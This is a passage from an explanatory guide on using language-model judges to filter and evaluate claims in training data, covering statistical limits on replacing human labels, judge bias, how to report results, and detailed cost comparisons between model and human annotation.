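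A poor teacher can add more noise than it removes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes how to remedy this with a weighted average of the teacher-assisted estimate and the estimate from human labels alone. The less closely the teacher's verdicts follow the human labels, the less weight the teacher-assisted estimate gets. With the best weight and an unlimited number of verdicts, *n* human labels give as precise an estimate as *n* / (1 − *ρ*²) human labels without a teacher, where *ρ* is the correlation between the teacher's verdicts and the human labels.

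This table shows what 300 human labels would be worth in the running example, with unlimited verdicts:

| Teacher | Basic formula | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 325 | 496 |
| First | 405 | 469 |
| Lenient | 286 | 331 |
| Accepts everything | 300 | 300 |

With the lenient teacher, the basic formula is worse than ignoring the teacher. Even the strict teacher, with the best weight, replaces only about 200 labels. A teacher that is useful as a filter may therefore save little of the work of measuring data quality.

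### The limit on saving human labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many model verdicts are used.

Suppose, for example, that a student answers 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and that a judge marks each answer by comparing it with its own. The judge is also right 90% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to the student's, and the two never choose the same wrong answer. The judge then rejects 19% of the student's answers, made up of the 10% that are wrong and another 9% that are right, on questions the judge got wrong. With this judge, 300 human labels are as useful as 570 would be without it. If the judge were right 99% of the time, they would be as useful as about 3,270.

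In experiments on an exam benchmark and a chat benchmark, Dorner and colleagues seldom saved more than half the labels, and did so only when models that were then among the best judged much weaker ones. Newer models can be better judges, but the theorem's limit depends on the judge's strength relative to the model under test, so it applies equally to today's best models when they judge each other. The limit need not apply to a teacher that can consult the source, because its task is easier than that of the student that wrote the claim. Such a teacher's value depends on how closely its verdicts match the human labels.

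High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate. If a judge agrees with people on 88% of claims, its pass rate can be as much as 12 points too high if all its mistakes are false accepts, or 12 points too low if they are all false rejects. The first teacher's pass rate is only 4 points too high because its 400 false rejects offset half of its 800 false accepts.

This bias affects developers who use the teacher to compare versions of a student. The ranking would still be right if the bias were the same for every version, but the bias can vary with the model judged. Dorner and colleagues describe a worst case in which the task has only two possible answers and every version gets right everything the judge does, and more. A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own then ranks the versions in exactly the wrong order, because it counts each extra right answer as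 a mistake.

### Reporting the result

A report should give readers enough information to recalculate the figures. That means the raw counts, the size of each sample, how the people who labelled it worked, the exact model and prompt, and an interval for every estimate. If the developer corrected the pass rate with error rates from an earlier batch, the report should give the uncorrected figure too and identify that batch. For the running example, a short version might read:

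> The teacher accepted 8,400 of 10,000 claims (84%). People who had not seen its verdicts labelled 200 random accepted claims and 200 random rejected ones. They found 19 unsupported claims among the accepted ones, so we estimate purity at 90.5% (95% interval 85.6% to 93.8%). They found 50 supported claims among the rejected ones, or 25% (19.5% to 31.4%). We estimate that 80% of the original 10,000 claims were supported (76.5% to 83.6%). We attach the model version, prompt, labelling guidelines and labels.

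## Cost compared with human annotation

A strong teacher model can check a claim for a few cents or less, while a person who has to read the source may cost thirty times as much. That ratio doesn't account for label quality or the human labels a developer still has to buy to test the teacher.

### Three ways to state the price

At the prices assumed in the budget below, a teacher model's verdict costs 1.8 cents and a human label costs 60 cents, about 33 times as much.

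The price per correct label is the price per label divided by the share of labels that are right. The first teacher in the running example is right on 88% of claims, so a correct label costs 2.0 cents. If the person is right on 95%, a correct label costs 63 cents, and the ratio of the person's price to the teacher's falls only to 31. This measure hardly penalises mistakes. Even a program that accepts every claim scores better than both, because 80% of its labels are correct and they cost nothing.

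The most useful figure for training data is the price of a dataset with the purity the developer needs. The table assumes that the two teachers make errors independently of each other, and that the human annotators do too.

| Who checks the 10,000 claims | Cost | Supported claims kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 8,000 | 80.0% |
| First teacher | $180 | 7,600 | 90.5% |
| First and strict teachers, and both must accept | $360 | 6,080 | 99.3% |
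| One person, wrong on 5% of claims | $6,000 | 7,600 | 98.7% |
| Three such people, by majority vote | $18,000 | 7,942 | 99.8% |

A developer who needs 95% purity can't use the first teacher alone. The two teachers together reach 95% but keep fewer claims. To end up with 7,600 supported claims, the student would have to write 12,500, and checking them all would cost $450.

The weak point is the assumption that errors in the labels are independent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than model data, so buying extra labels helps more with people than with models.

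### Early comparisons

The best-known early figures come from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). In the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, classified 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. The model cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the workers' price, and was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average.

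The team measured accuracy against labels from trained research assistants, using only the texts on which two assistants agreed. This still required paying for careful human labels, and it excluded the hardest texts. ChatGPT's accuracy at judging whether texts were relevant ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the assistants, but a model with a consistent bias would also give consistent answers. None of the tasks involved checking a claim against a source.

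*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFE, a system that is closer to claim checking. A language model splits a long answer into separate facts, searches Google for each one and decides whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts from the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected, SAFE agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 of them. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, while human annotation cost $4, about 21 times as much.

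The 76% doesn't show that SAFE is better at checking whether a source supports a fact, because the annotators had compared each fact with Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web. A true fact missing from Wikipedia, such as one about Hibo Wardere's memoir, would count as a human mistake in the recheck even if the annotator had followed the instructions.

### Prices from 2024 to 2026

Later studies report larger ratios, partly because they pay people more. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) looks for wrong labels in existing datasets. Its 1,200 labels from Mechanical Turk cost $572, or about 48 cents each, while one run of a prompt cost about $4.50 with GPT-4 and about $0.15 with PaLM 2. The paper estimates that models are 100 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as people. The $572 doesn't include the time the researchers spent reviewing the workers' labels and returning rejected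 items over about five rounds.

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label, which records which of two answers is better, costs from about $1 to more than $10. A label from a model costs less than one cent. Deciding whether a source supports a claim is a different task, but it can take a person as long as comparing two answers.

The price of human work depends heavily on how a study calculates it. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that sends most items to models and the most ambiguous ones to people. It is one of the few papers to hold quality constant, comparing the system's cost with that of fully manual labelling at the same accuracy (88.45%). The system was much cheaper under every pricing method. Human labelling costs 1.5 cents per item under one method and about 21 cents under another, which assumes five people each work for ten seconds at $15 an hour, so the choice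 of method alone can change the cost ratio 14-fold.

Model prices change quickly. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) estimates that labelling 620,000 texts with GPT-4 would have cost $8,990. The same number of tokens would cost about $109 with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic sells in late 2026. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July 2026 from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. By September, it was charging $0.10 for that model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, so a cost ratio calculated in early July for OpenAI's cheapest model would have been wrong by a factor of ten.

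Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* states that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, so nobody can buy labels at the prices in these older studies. Mechanical Turk workers are also no longer available through two other Amazon labelling services.

### GPT-4o and a person clean the same data

Cheaper labels are useful only if a student model trained on them performs as well as one trained on human labels. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, tested this with a system that answers questions about a Samsung television from its manual. Llama 3 8B wrote answers to 534 training questions. The first author corrected one copy of the answers by hand, GPT-4o corrected another, and Llama 3 70B corrected a third. The team then trained a separate copy of the 8B model on each of the three corrected sets, and another on the uncorrected answers.

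On 50 test questions, GPT-4o-mini calculated a FActScore, which is essentially the share of claims that the manual supports. Three linguistics students also rated 100 answers, half of them to harder questions from online forums.

| Training data | FActScore | Answers rated good, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.908 | 75 |
| Uncorrected answers | 0.880 | not rated |
| Corrected by a person | 0.881 | 69 |
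| Corrected by GPT-4o | 0.897 | 70 |
| Corrected by Llama 3 70B | 0.820 | not rated |

GPT-4o's corrections produced about as good a student model as the person's did, while Llama's produced a worse one than no corrections. None of these students beat the original model, so although GPT-4o could replace the person in this study, the corrections had no measurable benefit. With only 534 training questions and 100 rated answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between GPT-4o's corrections and the person's.

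Changing what the training data contained helped more. Lewis and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write new questions and answers from the manual, which GPT-4o then corrected. They added 100 examples in which the supplied passage didn't contain the answer and the model explained that it couldn't find one. The student trained on this data gave 91 good answers out of 100, significantly more than the original model's 75. Before paying for more careful checking, a developer should consider whether the training data lacks a kind of example that the student needs.

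### A budget for the running example

The cost of using a teacher model depends mainly on the number of input and output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, and an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. If each source is that long, and the instructions and claim add 500 tokens, each call uses 3,000 input tokens. A quote, a short comparison and a verdict add about 300 output tokens.

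The table uses prices from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.2* pages, as of November 2026, and from the company's general price list. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait.

| Judge | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | One call | One call in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.045 cents | 0.023 cents |
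| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 0.9 cents | 0.45 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 3.6 cents | 1.8 cents |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at the same standard prices as Sonnet, and GPT-6.2 Astra at the same standard prices as Fable. The most expensive judge in the table costs 80 times as much as the cheapest. Leung and colleagues found a 49-fold spread in cost at June 2026 prices, but no clear difference in how well the judges checked factual support.

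The budget uses Fable as the teacher. A developer would pay less if a labelled sample showed that a cheaper model was good enough. The budget also gives a price for a cascade in which Haiku judges every claim and passes 30% to Fable, close to the 31% in Li and colleagues' main test.

The cost of human annotation depends on reading time. A 2,500-token source has almost 1,900 words and takes about eight minutes to read. If judging each claim takes another two minutes and each source has ten claims, a person who labels all ten spends about three minutes per claim. In a random sample, most claims come from different sources, so each label takes about ten minutes, including the reading.

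The reference set has 400 claims, each labelled by two people. The audit has one label for each of 200 accepted and 200 rejected claims. Together they take 200 hours. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying at least $12 an hour. It also charges a fee, which the table leaves out. The $60 an hour for an expert is an illustration, and many doctors and lawyers would charge more.

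| Item | 10,000 claims, $12 an hour | 10,000 claims, $60 an hour | 1,000,000 claims, $12 an hour | 1,000,000 claims, $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | $56 | $56 | $5,625 | $5,625 |
| Reference set | $1,600 | $8,000 | $1,600 | $8,000 |
| Audit | $800 | $4,000 | $800 | $4,000 |
| Total with the cascade | $2,456 | $12,056 | $8,025 | $17,625 |
| Total with the teacher judging every claim | $2,580 | $12,180 | $20,400 | $30,000 |
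| One person labels every claim | $6,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |

At 10,000 claims, nearly all the money goes to people. Using the teacher brings the project to a little under half the cost of labelling everything by hand, although each teacher verdict costs only a thirty-third as much as a human label. The cascade saves $124. If the developer had to buy another 100 labels to set its threshold, they would cost more than that saving, at $200 even at the lower wage.

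At a million claims, the ratio is about 29 at the lower wage and 100 at the higher one, and the cascade saves more than $12,000. The models account for 70% of the cascade project's cost at the lower wage, but 200 hours of expert labelling still cost twice as much as the models. A run this long also needs more than one audit because a judge's behaviour can shift partway through, as Naboulsi found.

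The last row assumes a single label per claim and no check on the labellers, so it understates what reliable human labelling would cost.

Long sources add the most to the budget. Anthropic estimates that a research paper contains about 125,000 tokens. Having Fable read one would cost 50 cents per claim, even in a batch. Caching, in which the provider stores text the model has already processed, reduces the cost when several claims share a source. With the shorter sources in the budget, ten separate calls to Fable would cost 36 cents at standard prices, or about 17 cents with the instructions and source cached. This requires putting the source before the claim in the prompt.

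For very large datasets, a developer can have the teacher label a sample, then train a small model on those labels to judge the rest. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* estimates that labelling 1,000 texts and training a classifier would cost less than $15, compared with $8,990 for the teacher to label all 620,000. The developer needs to test the small model separately against human labels.

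### Where people cost less

Labelling everything by hand is cheaper for datasets of fewer than about 4,000 claims, because the reference set and audit take 200 hours whatever the size of the dataset, and a person could label 4,000 claims in that time. A developer could use smaller samples, but the error-rate estimates would be less certain. Another option is to choose sources at random and label every claim from each, which takes three minutes per claim instead of ten. But claims from the same source often share mistakes, so 400 of them give less information than 400 from different sources.

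Human annotation can also cost no more than a model when a person can judge quickly but the model needs long reasoning. At $12 an hour, ten seconds of a person's time costs 3.3 cents. If Fable wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, those tokens alone would cost 4 cents at batch prices. A cheaper model might do the job for much less, so the comparison favours people only where cheaper models fail.

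Using a model judge to measure a student's accuracy saves less money than the judge's low price suggests. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge no more accurate than the student can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Human review is an expensive way to recover doubtful claims, however. Reviewing the 2,660 claims on which the first and strict teachers disagreed would take a person 222 hours, at about five minutes per claim. At the lower wage, that is roughly $1.45 for each of the 1,840 supported claims recovered, compared with about 6 cents per supported claim kept when both teachers check newly written claims.

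### Costs missing from the ratios

A developer may have to measure the judge's error rates again whenever the provider replaces the model. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol as its main models. By November, it had added GPT-6.2 Astra and replaced GPT-6 Sol with versions 6.1 and 6.2. The human labels are still valid when the judge changes, so the developer only has to run the new judge on the 400 reference claims, which costs about $7 at Fable's batch price. If the student has also changed, the developer may need a new reference set, which costs $1,600 or $8,000. Keeping the older judge avoids this work but can cost more, since GPT-6 Astra is 25% more expensive than its replacement.

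Wrong rejections cost little when the student can write another claim for a fraction of a cent, but they are expensive when people wrote the examples. If an expert charged $5 per example, the strict teacher's 1,600 wrong rejections would waste $8,000, far more than the cost of using the teacher. Replacing a rejected example doesn't help if the judge always rejects that kind, as may have happened with Rai's difficult pairs.

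Writing the rules, prompts and labelling guidelines also takes developer time. A week at $60 an hour costs $2,400, as much as all the human labels in the cheaper version of the budget. Labelling by hand also needs guidelines, but it doesn't require writing code or testing the judge.

A fault unnoticed before training can cost more than any of these items. If training and testing the student again would cost $5,000, an $800 audit pays for itself when it prevents a second run in at least 16% of projects. An audit by experts costs $4,000, so it would have to prevent a second run in at least 80% of projects. A developer who can't justify that could use trained non-experts for most of the audit and pay an expert to review only the claims they find difficult.
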